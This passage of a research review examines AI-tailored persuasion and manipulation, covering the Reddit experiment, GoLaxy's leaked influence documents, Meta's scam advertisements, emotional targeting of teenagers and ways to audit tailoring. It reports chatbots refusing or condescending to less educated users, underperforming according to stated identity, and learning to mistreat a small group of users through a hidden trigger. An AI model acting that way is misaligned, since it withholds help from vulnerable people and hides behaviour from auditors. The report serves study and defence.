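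The researchers apologised for the disruption but defended the study as socially important and said that a person had checked every comment for harm before it was posted. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and at first thought a ban on publication would be disproportionate. After Reddit said it would make legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish.

### GoLaxy

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of documents in Chinese. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts that Goldstein pasted parts of them into a language model overnight to identify them. The documents came from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company founded by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reported in August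 2025 that it could not independently verify the documents. Goldstein and Benson have since made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*, so others can examine it.

GoLaxy claimed to collect four million posts from X and 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). It also claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, and to track more than 2,000 other American political and public figures. Every member of Congress named in the documents was a Republican. The documents do not show how detailed the American profiles are or what GoLaxy did with them.

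The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) gives a different account of the Congress data, based on an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab. It describes a template for a US elections dashboard covering all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. The number 117 appears in both accounts, so one of them may be based on a misreading.

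The files on Taiwan include about 23 million household registration records and 170 profiles of politicians, with details such as education, religion, employment and party. A database of political parties has a field for each party's attitude towards China. Another project was meant to sort people named in news articles into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and neutral figures, with at least 1,000 important people in each category. These are mainly biographical and political labels. The claim that GoLaxy builds psychological profiles comes from the Vanderbilt researchers' reading of the documents, and the company denies it.

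In its sales material, GoLaxy described a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that could identify targets, write content for particular audiences and publish it through hundreds of lifelike accounts. Goldstein told The Record that generative AI makes it possible to create detailed personas that are "in theory, tailored to the individual". GoLaxy said it had picked out about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders from 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong, but this does not show that it wrote a different message for each of them.

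There is better evidence that GoLaxy used older methods. According to the documents, it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policies, apparently without much effect. Shortly before Taiwan's 2024 election, it recommended messages that could exploit divisions among voters, but it is unclear whether GoPro ever generated and distributed such messages automatically. Former officials and other experts disagree about whether the effort worked. Either side can cite the election result, because the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing opposed, stayed in power but in a weaker position.

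Doublethink Lab linked four social media accounts to GoLaxy with confidence, partly because the company's engineers followed or befriended two of them. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) adds that the accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy had trouble creating fake personas on Facebook and was short of money. To avoid detection, it gave each persona its own device, a stable internet address and a consistent time zone, which makes every additional account more expensive. Most systems of this kind in China still depend on human operators.

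GoLaxy told The New York Times that it had built no bot network, had done no work on elections or Hong Kong, mainly used open data, and had no ties to any government agency. After the newspaper contacted it, the company removed references to its government security work from its website. Former US officials said American spy agencies had confirmed its partnerships with Chinese intelligence. They had seen no evidence that it had conducted influence operations in the United States.

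### Why laboratory results have had so little visible effect

In paid experiments, AI has changed more opinions than champion debaters and raised more money than professional canvassers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for similar effects in that year's US midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and about 90% of that was spent by Republicans, who lost heavily. One campaign used chatbots to text voters. Of the voters it targeted, 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

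Because so few people replied, even a large laboratory effect would produce a very small average shift among everyone the campaign targeted. If everyone who replied to a text moved by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, the average effect of a conversation in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the overall shift would be 0.017 × 9.4, or about 0.16 points. The true figure is probably lower, since many of those who replied will have left before the chatbot had presented its argument.

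Simon also thinks that attention is the main obstacle, and that changing an opinion somebody already holds is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A saving of roughly a quarter to a half would matter to any campaign, but it is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing messages, because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

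Tadepalli suggests that paid experiments also make persuasion easier because participants have agreed to a long conversation, may trust the chatbot by default, and may not care much about the issue. The Reddit experiment fits this explanation well, even though nobody paid the users. Everyone who posted there had asked strangers to challenge their opinion, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

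Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to AI's limited real-world impact than to experimental results, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional. This estimate covers much more than winning a text debate, including building relationships and holding a crowd's attention. Linch also points out that experiments could understate the danger, because ethical rules prevent researchers from letting a model lie as freely as the Reddit accounts did.

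Election results cannot rule out small effects. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is decent evidence against a very large effect. However, in a race with four million voters, a campaign that persuaded one voter in a thousand to switch sides would change the margin by 8,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. That could decide a close race, but a four-point polling error would hide it. AI-generated advertisements are also a poor test of conversational persuasion because viewers cannot argue with them.

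Tadepalli's other evidence, on foreign influence operations, was already out of date. He relied on OpenAI's first report on the subject, in which none of five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that in October 2026 OpenAI rated a Russian operation at 5 and an Iranian one at 4. The Russian group ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. It also spread fake audio clips, one of which led the Bolivian government to deny that it was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but readers seldom reacted to them.

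These operations show that AI can help spread propaganda, but neither, as Johnson describes it, depended on profiles of individual readers. To reach people, the operators relied on the audiences of news outlets and the credibility of a research centre. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another false front that appears to have reached relatively few people despite elaborate preparation, including copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" favourable to Russia. OpenAI's scale measures spread, not persuasion. A government's denial shows that officials took a rumour seriously, but not how many people believed it.

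Some successful campaigns may have escaped notice. GoLaxy came to light only through a leak, the details of the gun owners' campaign took about nine years to come out, and the Reddit moderators found out because the researchers told them. OpenAI can catch only operations that use its own models. But concealment cannot explain the 1.7% response rate, because the campaign itself reported that figure. Low reach is the better-supported explanation for most of the gap, with poor measurement hiding any remaining small effects.

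Tadepalli's argument does not cover an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. Such an AI would already have the users' attention, and the company running it could measure its influence on them with a hidden experiment like the one Facebook ran in 2012.

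## Who is harmed and how

Fraud is one of the best-documented harms connected with personalised delivery, because much of the evidence comes from a platform's own estimates. Small average effects on voters are a poor guide to the harm to someone who clicks on a fraudulent investment advertisement and then sees more of them.

### Scam advertisements

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents, in an article reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's staff had estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements, those with clear signs of fraud, every day. The company had projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in $16 billion in 2024, about 10% of its revenue. Its safety staff thought its platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

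According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the delivery system treats the click as a sign of interest. In Meta's auction, a click raises the predicted chance that the same person will respond to a similar advertisement, so the next scam can win with a lower bid, even if the software never identifies that person as gullible.

Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. It charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold extra to win an auction. Suppose a scammer bids $10 and the predicted response is 1.2% for an ordinary user and 3% for someone who has clicked on scams before. Ignoring quality scores, the advertisement's score is the bid times the predicted response, or 0.12 and 0.30, so it beats a rival scoring 0.10 in both auctions. If the penalty halves the value of the bid,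 the scores fall to 0.06 and 0.15, and only the person who clicked before still sees the scam. Such a penalty would reduce the number of scam advertisements but give the least protection to the people most likely to respond to them.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He declined to give a corrected figure. He said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that tests of the penalty had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

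The documents leave little doubt that Meta delivered fraud on a huge scale. Personalisation probably increases the losses of people who have already responded to a scam, but Reuters gave no figure for the increase. Many scams don't need an advertising system. Meta's staff counted another 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, such as fake dating profiles and messages from hijacked accounts.

### Teenagers' moods

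In 2017 the newspaper The Australian obtained a 23-page Facebook document about users as young as 14. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document described how algorithms could use young people's posts and contacts to detect when they felt "worthless", "insecure" or "stressed", and how advertisers could reach them when they needed a confidence boost. *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (Cabulea, 2017) reported that the analysis used data from more than six million young people.

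Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis on anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. It admitted that the research had bypassed its review process.

Sarah Wynn-Williams (2025), a former member of Facebook's policy team, gave the US Senate a very different account in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*. She wrote that the company systematically identified teenagers in a fragile emotional state and sold advertisers access to them. She cited marketing research from 2016 that advised advertisers on how to "tap into emotions", and a patent application for inferring personality from users' communications. Neither establishes that any advertiser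 bought access to unhappy teenagers, so that part of her account rests on her own testimony.

Senator Charles Grassley (2025) had already put other evidence to Zuckerberg in a letter of 16 April. Wynn-Williams had alleged that when a girl deleted a selfie, advertisers would target her with beauty products and weight-loss supplements. Grassley's office had also obtained messages between Facebook executives who were drafting a response to the Australian article. Joel Kaplan, a vice-president, asked whether the company really could not confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or mood. Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." This is not an admission, but it fits poorly with the company's flat public denial.

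Facebook's denial that it offered a targeting tool could also be literally true without protecting anyone, because the system that delivers advertisements could produce the same result. If girls who have just deleted a selfie click more often on beauty advertisements, a system that learns from recent activity may show them more such advertisements, even though no advertiser can select "insecure" as a targeting option.

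The charity Money and Mental Health argues that the timing could matter because people who feel low find it harder to resist spending, and any relief from a purchase soon gives way to self-blame. Such harm is plausible, but nobody in the dispute over the leak has measured how the advertisements affected teenagers. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). That case concerned addiction to social media, so it does not resolve the dispute over emotional targeting.

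### How a small average can hide a large effect

Experiments on tailored messages mostly report averages, and an average can be small even when the effect on some people is severe. Suppose an advertisement pushes people towards the more expensive of two loans. If 2% of the audience become 25 percentage points more likely to choose it and nobody else is affected, the average effect is

0.02 × 25 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.5 pp

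Other patterns give the same average.

| Who the advertisement moves | Average effect | Expensive loans per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.5 pp | 0.5 pp | 5,000 more, spread over the whole audience |
| 2% of people, by 25 pp | 0.5 pp | 5,000 more, all among the same 20,000 people |
| 10% of people by +10 pp and 5% by −10 pp | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 pp | 10,000 more in one group, 5,000 fewer in another |

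The lender earns the same from the first two patterns. But in the second, the advertisement leaves one in four of the susceptible people with a worse loan. If the same people respond to the next campaign, they will bear most of the harm from that one too.

An ordinary experiment would probably miss this effect. If half the audience would choose the expensive loan anyway, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of half a percentage point. If they could identify the susceptible 2% in advance, they would need fewer than 60 in each group. But researchers often exclude vulnerable people for their own safety, as Sabour and colleagues did in their test of manipulative chatbots. A platform has far larger samples and can look for the groups that respond most.

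A small average effect does not always conceal a large harm. The 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for personalisation could reflect a slight effect on everyone. To distinguish this from a large effect on a few, researchers have to report results separately for the people most likely to be susceptible, and choose those groups beforehand so that they do not mistake a chance result for a real effect.

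### Offers and answers that some people never get

Tailoring can also harm people by leaving them out. Someone who never sees a job advertisement, a discount or a product warning has no reason to complain, because they don't know that others saw it. Bol, Strycharz and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability in a tracked society*, combined survey answers with records of the commercial content that respondents saw on Facebook. Health content went mostly to users who were older, female, in poorer health or more trusting of online companies. Some of it may have come from pages they chose to follow, and good content could help them, but misleading content is risky because the people who see most of it tend to be in poorer health or more trusting. Audits have established that job advertisements reach some groups less than others, but it is harder to show how many people missed a job as a result.

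Chatbots raise a similar problem, since two people can ask the same question and get answers of different quality. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested three models from 2024 by putting short biographies before multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, the biographies were similarly worded and described people with the same hobbies but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science exam questions answered correctly.

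| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| Well educated, US | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Well educated, Iran | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Less educated, US | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Less educated, Iran | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points when the user's biography described a less educated Iranian, while GPT-4's barely changed. Llama did much worse with any biography, including that of a well-educated American, so its errors seem to come more from distraction by the added text than from prejudice. In a separate test on common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users who were less educated or wrote imperfect English.

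Claude declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.6% when it had no user biography. Many of its replies were condescending or mocked the user's English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe one case in which it would not say when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs and suggested talking about something closer to the user's interests, such as fishing. It answered the same question correctly for other users.

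A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the right information. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3's answers changed with the identity the user stated, although the facts could be recovered from the model's internal activity regardless of that identity. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and training may also discourage a model from answering people it might misinform.

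The biographies were often caricatures, and few people introduce themselves that way, although a chatbot's memory can supply similar facts. The models are also old, and results like these can go out of date quickly. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) measured how strongly current models favoured an elite education when deciding how much money to invest. Between September and October 2026, the preference fell from 0.34 to 0.17 standard deviations in one OpenAI model and rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in one of Anthropic's. The study tested decisions about people rather than answers to them, but the fairness of a chatbot's answers may change just as quickly.

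More recent work suggests that models give worse answers to requests that are less well written, even without a biography of the user. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated real Chinese requests for help with writing into English at different levels of fluency and gave 5,000 versions to 34 open models. They rated each request from 1 to 4 on qualities such as development of ideas, vocabulary and spelling. Each extra point on one of these qualities was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. Raising a request from 1 to 4 on the most influential quality would therefore add about 0.42 points, twice the 0.21 associated with using a model ten times the size.

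The models tended to answer thinly developed requests with weaker writing, though they did not copy the users' spelling mistakes. Prejudice may have little to do with this, because a less fluent request can also be less clear. But when Zhou and colleagues compared requests with closely matched meanings, the more fluent ones still generally got better answers, though better grammar on its own did not help. The requests were machine translations, not written by real learners, and the answers were graded by another model, which agreed only moderately with human judges (a correlation of 0.55). Even so, people who use a chatbot to make up for limited English seem likely to get less help from it.

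The topic of an earlier conversation can affect a model's advice more than the user's demographic group does. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, took real conversations with people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other facts, and added a question such as what salary to ask for. Where three open models treated groups differently, the suggested salaries for the two groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and never by more than $883. But from one conversation to another, suggestions could differ by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation, such as travel or a job search, best predicted the suggestion. Judged only by group averages, these models would seem nearly fair, yet an individual could lose a great deal of money because of an irrelevant earlier chat.

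### People with the wrong profile

A false profile can do harm even when the system works as its designers intended. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users have a gambling problem, and the software flags 16 of them and 98 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 people it flags, or 14%, have the problem. A casino could still profit from sending all of them bonus offers. If a lender used the same list to deny people its best rate, 98 would lose money because of a problem they don't have, probably without learning why.

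Profiling errors affect some groups more than others. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to guess users' characteristics from nearly 7,500 conversations. For only two of the seven characteristics, gender and English fluency, was it more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. It guessed "male", "18–34" and "native speaker" too often, so a service that relied on it would misclassify women, older people and non-native speakers more often.

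The form of a profile also affects how a model responds. In an example from *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), a small Llama model had to answer a question about confidence in elections as a 57-year-old Serbian clerical worker would. Its answer when it received the facts about the worker as a list contradicted its answer when it had to infer them from a conversation. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found a similar inconsistency in two open models. The models refused more often when users stated that they were Black. They refused hardly any requests worded in African American English, but the content they gave in response was less carefully filtered.

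A pupil who is still learning English may write "pizza" for a triangle because she doesn't know the English word. According to *Separating Math Errors from Language Barriers*, current AI assessment systems systematically mistake such answers for errors in mathematics. The school could then give her remedial geometry when she needs help with vocabulary. English learners in Grade 3 already have about 2.6 times the odds of being identified for special education, though the gap shrinks once researchers account for other differences. The AI systems' misreading is documented, but any claim that it has put children in the wrong classes is conjecture.

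People can seldom correct a profile they cannot see. Errors can also go undetected by the system itself. If it stops showing someone training courses because it predicts they won't be interested, it never records the clicks that would show the prediction was wrong.

### Different promises to different voters

Suppose a candidate has the money to build one hospital and promises it to each of two towns. If the candidate made these promises at a public meeting or on television, somebody from the other town would probably notice. With tailored advertisements, each town sees only its own promise, so the people best placed to object don't know about the other one.

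In *Algorithmic Personalization Features and Democratic Values*, Bassan builds a general argument on this kind of exclusion. On a deliberative theory of democracy, an election gives the winner a mandate only if voters have had an adequate chance to discuss the choice, which requires that opponents can hear a claim and answer it. When platforms send partial or contradictory messages to selected audiences and keep those messages from people who might correct or protest against them, voters lack that chance, even if they all freely pick a candidate. The argument is much weaker on a theory that treats voting alone as enough for a mandate, though the two towns have still been deceived.

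Politicians told different audiences different things long before the internet, and public archives now make some of these messages easier to compare. Journalists caught the contradictory advertisements about Kamala Harris using data that Snapchat publishes. However, an archive helps only if somebody checks it before the vote. Private conversations with a campaign's chatbot would be even harder to compare, because each voter may get a different version.

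This argument is often confused with the claim that algorithms put people in *filter bubbles*, where they see only news that matches their views. The evidence for strong versions of that claim is weak. Bassan cites a 2018 study of news recommendations in which Efrat Nechushtai and Seth Lewis found that the five most recommended news organisations accounted for 69% of all recommendations. This looks more like people being sent to the same few organisations than each person getting different news, although people can read different stories from the same organisation.

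Exposing people in a filter bubble to opposing views would not necessarily make them more moderate either. Bassan cites an experiment on search algorithms by Jaeho Cho and colleagues, which suggests that information challenging people's existing views can make them more ambivalent and perhaps less hostile to the other side. But the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans drew on other research in which opposing posts made users more partisan.

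The shared-record argument does not depend on filter bubbles existing. Two neighbours who read the same newspaper can still receive incompatible promises from the same candidate. Campaigns have certainly sent contradictory messages, and some voters have probably judged candidates on claims that their opponents never had a chance to answer. The claim that this has weakened democracy as a whole remains conjecture.

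### Wrongs that need no effect

Some critics of covert tailoring believe that it wrongs people even when it fails to influence them, though failure reduces the damage. They object that the sender has used private knowledge to get around someone's judgement, when they could have given reasons and accepted the person's answer. If a stranger read your diary to find out what frightens you, then sent you an email designed to play on that fear, most people would say the stranger had wronged you, even if the email went straight to your spam folder, so you lost nothing and changed no decision.

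The privacy complaint starts earlier, when a company infers something a person chose not to disclose. A correct guess about somebody's religion or illness takes away their control over who knows it, while a wrong guess attaches a false description to them. Either can matter to people who don't object to the message, like the gun owner who was angry about Cambridge Analytica.

The usual reply is that influence is everywhere. Shops choose what to put at eye level, and friends choose their words. Bassan accepts that any system for distributing content has to put some things ahead of others. If every such choice wronged somebody, the word "wrong" would lose its meaning. A rule against influence would also forbid ordinary kindness, such as when a friend who knows you are grieving gently steers the conversation without telling you why.

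This is a good answer to anyone who objects to influence as such, but it does not show that all influence is alike. The friend could explain afterwards what they were doing, and you would probably be grateful. A company that picks the evening when a teenager feels worthless to sell her a diet product would have much more trouble explaining itself. Mark Bartholomew, a law professor quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Facebook has ability to let advertisers know when teens feel ‘worthless.’* (2017), similarly said that the focus on fragile emotions crossed the line from persuasion to manipulation, and that advertising to children has stricter standards anyway.

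The comparison with a burglar works less well when an auction matched the message to the person and nobody meant to exploit that person's fear. If anyone did wrong in that case, it was by being careless. Experiments cannot settle whether such carelessness is as bad as a deliberate attempt to exploit someone, because the disagreement is about responsibility rather than effects.

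## How tailored manipulation can be detected and resisted

A person who sees a frightening advertisement for a burglar alarm cannot tell whether everyone got the same one or whether software picked it based on their browsing history, because they have no other version to compare it with. A journalist may collect every version, but usually not the profiles that determined who saw which. To show that a campaign tailored its messages, an investigator has to connect the messages with the profiles. Proving manipulation is harder, because tailoring can also serve an honest purpose.

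### Advertisement archives

Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish an archive of the advertisements they show. Each entry must include the advertisement, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached.

Advertising archives work well when the sender targeted people by a visible trait, such as location. Snapchat's published data exposed the contradictory advertisements about Kamala Harris because the sender had targeted them by ZIP code. Matching by personality is much harder to spot. Suppose an alarm company reaches equal numbers of men and women, and the delivery software shows a masked intruder to the half of the audience who worry most and a smiling family to the rest. If that half includes 55% of the women and 45% of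 the men, the intruder version's audience would be 55% female with perfect sorting, but only 51% female if the software sorted 60% of people correctly. An archive that listed the audience by gender would show almost nothing unusual, and the company, having chosen no targeting criteria, would have none to declare.

Archives also leave out ordinary posts and private messages. Some companies have fought the duty to publish. Amazon won a court order that delayed publication of information about its advertisers, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned the order (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

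### Test accounts

An auditor can create accounts that differ in one respect, such as whether they read articles about burglary, and compare what the platform shows them. Because the auditor controls this difference, they can establish that an account's behaviour changed what the platform showed it.

The auditor needs many accounts because rival bids change constantly, so even identical accounts see different advertisements. Suppose each account sees one alarm advertisement, and 60% of the "anxious" accounts and 40% of the "calm" ones see the intruder version. The auditor would need nearly 100 accounts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Platforms also try to remove fake accounts, and a few weeks of scripted clicks poorly imitate a real person's history, so the platform may still be treating real people differently even if the auditor's accounts all see the same things.

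Audits can easily miss manipulation that targets only a few users. In the feedback-training experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to mistreat the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. An auditor who drew test profiles at random from such a population would need about 150 for a 95% chance of including at least one exploitable user. The trigger may also be something no auditor would think to vary, such as the user's favourite colour, which was the trigger in one of those experiments.

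### Donated data

Unlike invented accounts, volunteers can supply a real history together with the messages they received. The browser plugin that collected advertisements from 891 Australians worked this way. EU data-protection law also gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which they can pass on to researchers.

Dash and colleagues used ChatGPT records that people had obtained through this right. These records showed what ChatGPT had stored about real people, which a test account could not have done. Each volunteer had to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The files contained the conversations, their times, the models used and users' ratings of answers. They also included the internal messages ChatGPT used to save memories, so the researchers could trace each memory to the remark that prompted it.

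Donors are seldom typical, however. Of the 80 people in this study, 58 were men and only two were 65 or older. Small groups of donors will also miss most narrow campaigns. An advertisement that reached one in a thousand Australian Facebook users would, on average, have reached fewer than one of the 891 volunteers. If two donors received different versions of an advertisement, their records would not show which of the many differences between the donors was the reason.

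### "Why am I seeing this?"

The platform knows more than anyone else about why a user sees an advertisement, and some platforms offer to explain it. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* criticised Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button in 2021 because it gave only superficial information, and only to users who asked. An explanation such as "the advertiser wants to reach women aged 25 to 40" describes the targeting but leaves out the delivery software's prediction, which may have mattered more and is hard to put into words. A more useful explanation would show the other versions of the advertisement and describe who received them.

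Companies have a commercial reason to keep explanations vague. The same paper cites experiments in which advertisements became less effective once people learned that the sender had used data from outside the platform or inferred something about them.

### What researchers can demand from platforms

Researchers used to collect much of their data through APIs, which let their software request posts in bulk. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal right to some data.

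*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to get data from platforms. For public data, such as posts that anyone can read, they apply directly to the platform under Article 40(12). For data that the public cannot see, a national regulator must vet them and make the request on their behalf under Article 40(4). Coimisiún na Meán decides most of these cases because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

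Vetted access is the method most likely to expose tailoring, because it could in principle let researchers combine a platform's profiles with its records of who saw what, but it has produced nothing so far. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarises a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a social-science institute. Weller reported that regulators had not yet approved any request for non-public data, almost a year after applications opened.

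Goanta and Iamnitchi describe one of the rejections in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Their team, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data to study how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria, including data security and independence from commercial interests. It found that they had not proved they were researchers, because their documents were not in one of its official languages. They advise colleagues to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

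A successful applicant may still have to wait. According to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request, enter mediation or challenge the request under Irish law. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, notes that platforms fear "fishing expeditions", while researchers warn that having to make very precise requests could stop them from finding risks nobody has anticipated. The researchers' worry seems justified for tailoring, since outsiders can hardly name a field in a database they have never seen. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns describes these as underdeveloped and superficial.

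In December 2025 the European Commission found X in breach of its duties on its advertisement archive and on researchers' access to public data. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave it six months to carry the plan out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026), so the deadline is January 2027. Meta's binding commitments of November 2026 cover reports of illegal content and complaints about moderation, not research data.

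Regulators can also investigate for themselves. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of scam advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Those totals show the scale, but not whether the ad-delivery software concentrated the scams on people who had clicked on one before.

### Why private conversations are harder to check

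A chatbot can write a different message for each person and send it in a private chat. No public archive contains the text, and there may be no second version to compare it with.

Test accounts still help detect manipulation. Jiang and colleagues used invented customers to catch airline assistants exploiting a customer's shortage of money. But they had written the hidden company instructions themselves, and somebody testing a real airline's assistant would not know its instructions. Donated conversations can also leave out relevant information. If a system writes a dozen replies and sends the one it predicts will be most persuasive, the user's records may contain only that one.

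Peers reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. Bruns explains that ChatGPT includes search functions and that the DSA has no separate category for AI services. The designation brings ChatGPT under the rules on researcher access, but regulators will probably be especially cautious about releasing private conversations, which are among the most sensitive records a company can hold. A political campaign's own chatbot would usually have far too few users to fall under these rules.

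### Software that flags matching text

If outsiders cannot see the profile, a person's own device might compare incoming messages with the data it holds about its owner. Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (*Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, 2023) built a language model for this purpose, using Reddit forums where people post short stories and others comment on them.

They first trained a model on the comments of 1,105 users who had completed a Big Five questionnaire. Its estimates of people's traits from their writing correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.33 on average. They then applied it to 10,050 other users and trained a second model to predict those estimated traits from a story each user had liked. This trained the second model to link texts to the kinds of people they appeal to, without further questionnaires.

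Its predictions correlated with the estimated traits at only 0.13. When the researchers compared the predictions with real questionnaire scores from 939 people, the average correlation was 0.05, and only neuroticism (0.11) and openness (0.10) showed a detectable relationship. By the arcsine formula, predictions with a correlation of 0.10 place about 53% of people on the correct side of the median.

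The model did better at rating the text itself. The researchers had it rate more than 1,500 British political advertisements from Facebook's archive for openness, then picked 20 from the highest tenth and 20 from the lowest. Fifty people who read them agreed that the first group suited open-minded readers more. This is encouraging, but the test used extreme examples, and most advertisements fall in between.

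Simchon and colleagues suggest a browser extension that would gradually learn its user's personality and warn them about political advertisements that match it. Even an accurate extension would raise many false alarms, because an advertisement can match someone's personality by coincidence. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 advertisements a person sees are deliberately matched to their personality, and the extension flags 40 of those and 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 warnings, or 17%, would be correct. The extension would also create another psychological profile of its user, which could harm them if it leaked.

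### Warnings

Carrella and colleagues used the same model to choose advertisements for their experiments on warning popups. In the later experiments, they told participants that a browser extension had generated the warning. Participants rated each advertisement's persuasiveness on a five-point scale.

| Experiment | Advantage of matched advertisements, in points | Drop with the warning, in points | Share of the advantage removed |
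|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 12% |
| 2a | 0.149 | 0.033 | 22% |
| 2b | 0.171 | 0.063 | 37% |

Only the last drop was statistically significant, and only narrowly. The researchers treated any effect smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, and all three results passed that test. But the advantage of matching was at most 0.215 points, so a warning that removed half of it could also have passed. The experiments are good evidence that a popup does not eliminate the advantage, but they don't show whether it removes a modest part of it.

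The participants also knew that the matching used their own answers to earlier surveys, and people tend to mind that less than covert inference. A warning that software had secretly worked out their weaknesses might have put them off more. But some people may have read the popup as a recommendation. A dissertation by Jansen partly supports both ideas. In one experiment, people who realised that a politician's advertisement was targeted resisted it and thought less of the politician. In another, a disclosure modelled on Instagram's pandemic misinformation labels made people more likely to notice the targeting, but they then saw more benefits in it and were no more worried about privacy.

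Disclosure did not clearly protect people in the e-book or virtual-reality experiments either, but it may deter senders. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a political campaign's outreach, described as either informative or persuasive and as coming from either a person or a chatbot. In both countries, people found the outreach less acceptable and trusted the organisation behind it less when it was openly persuasive or came from a chatbot. A campaign that had to disclose its use of a persuasive chatbot might therefore decide against using one. But nobody in the study talked to a chatbot, and people may react differently to a conversation they enjoy.

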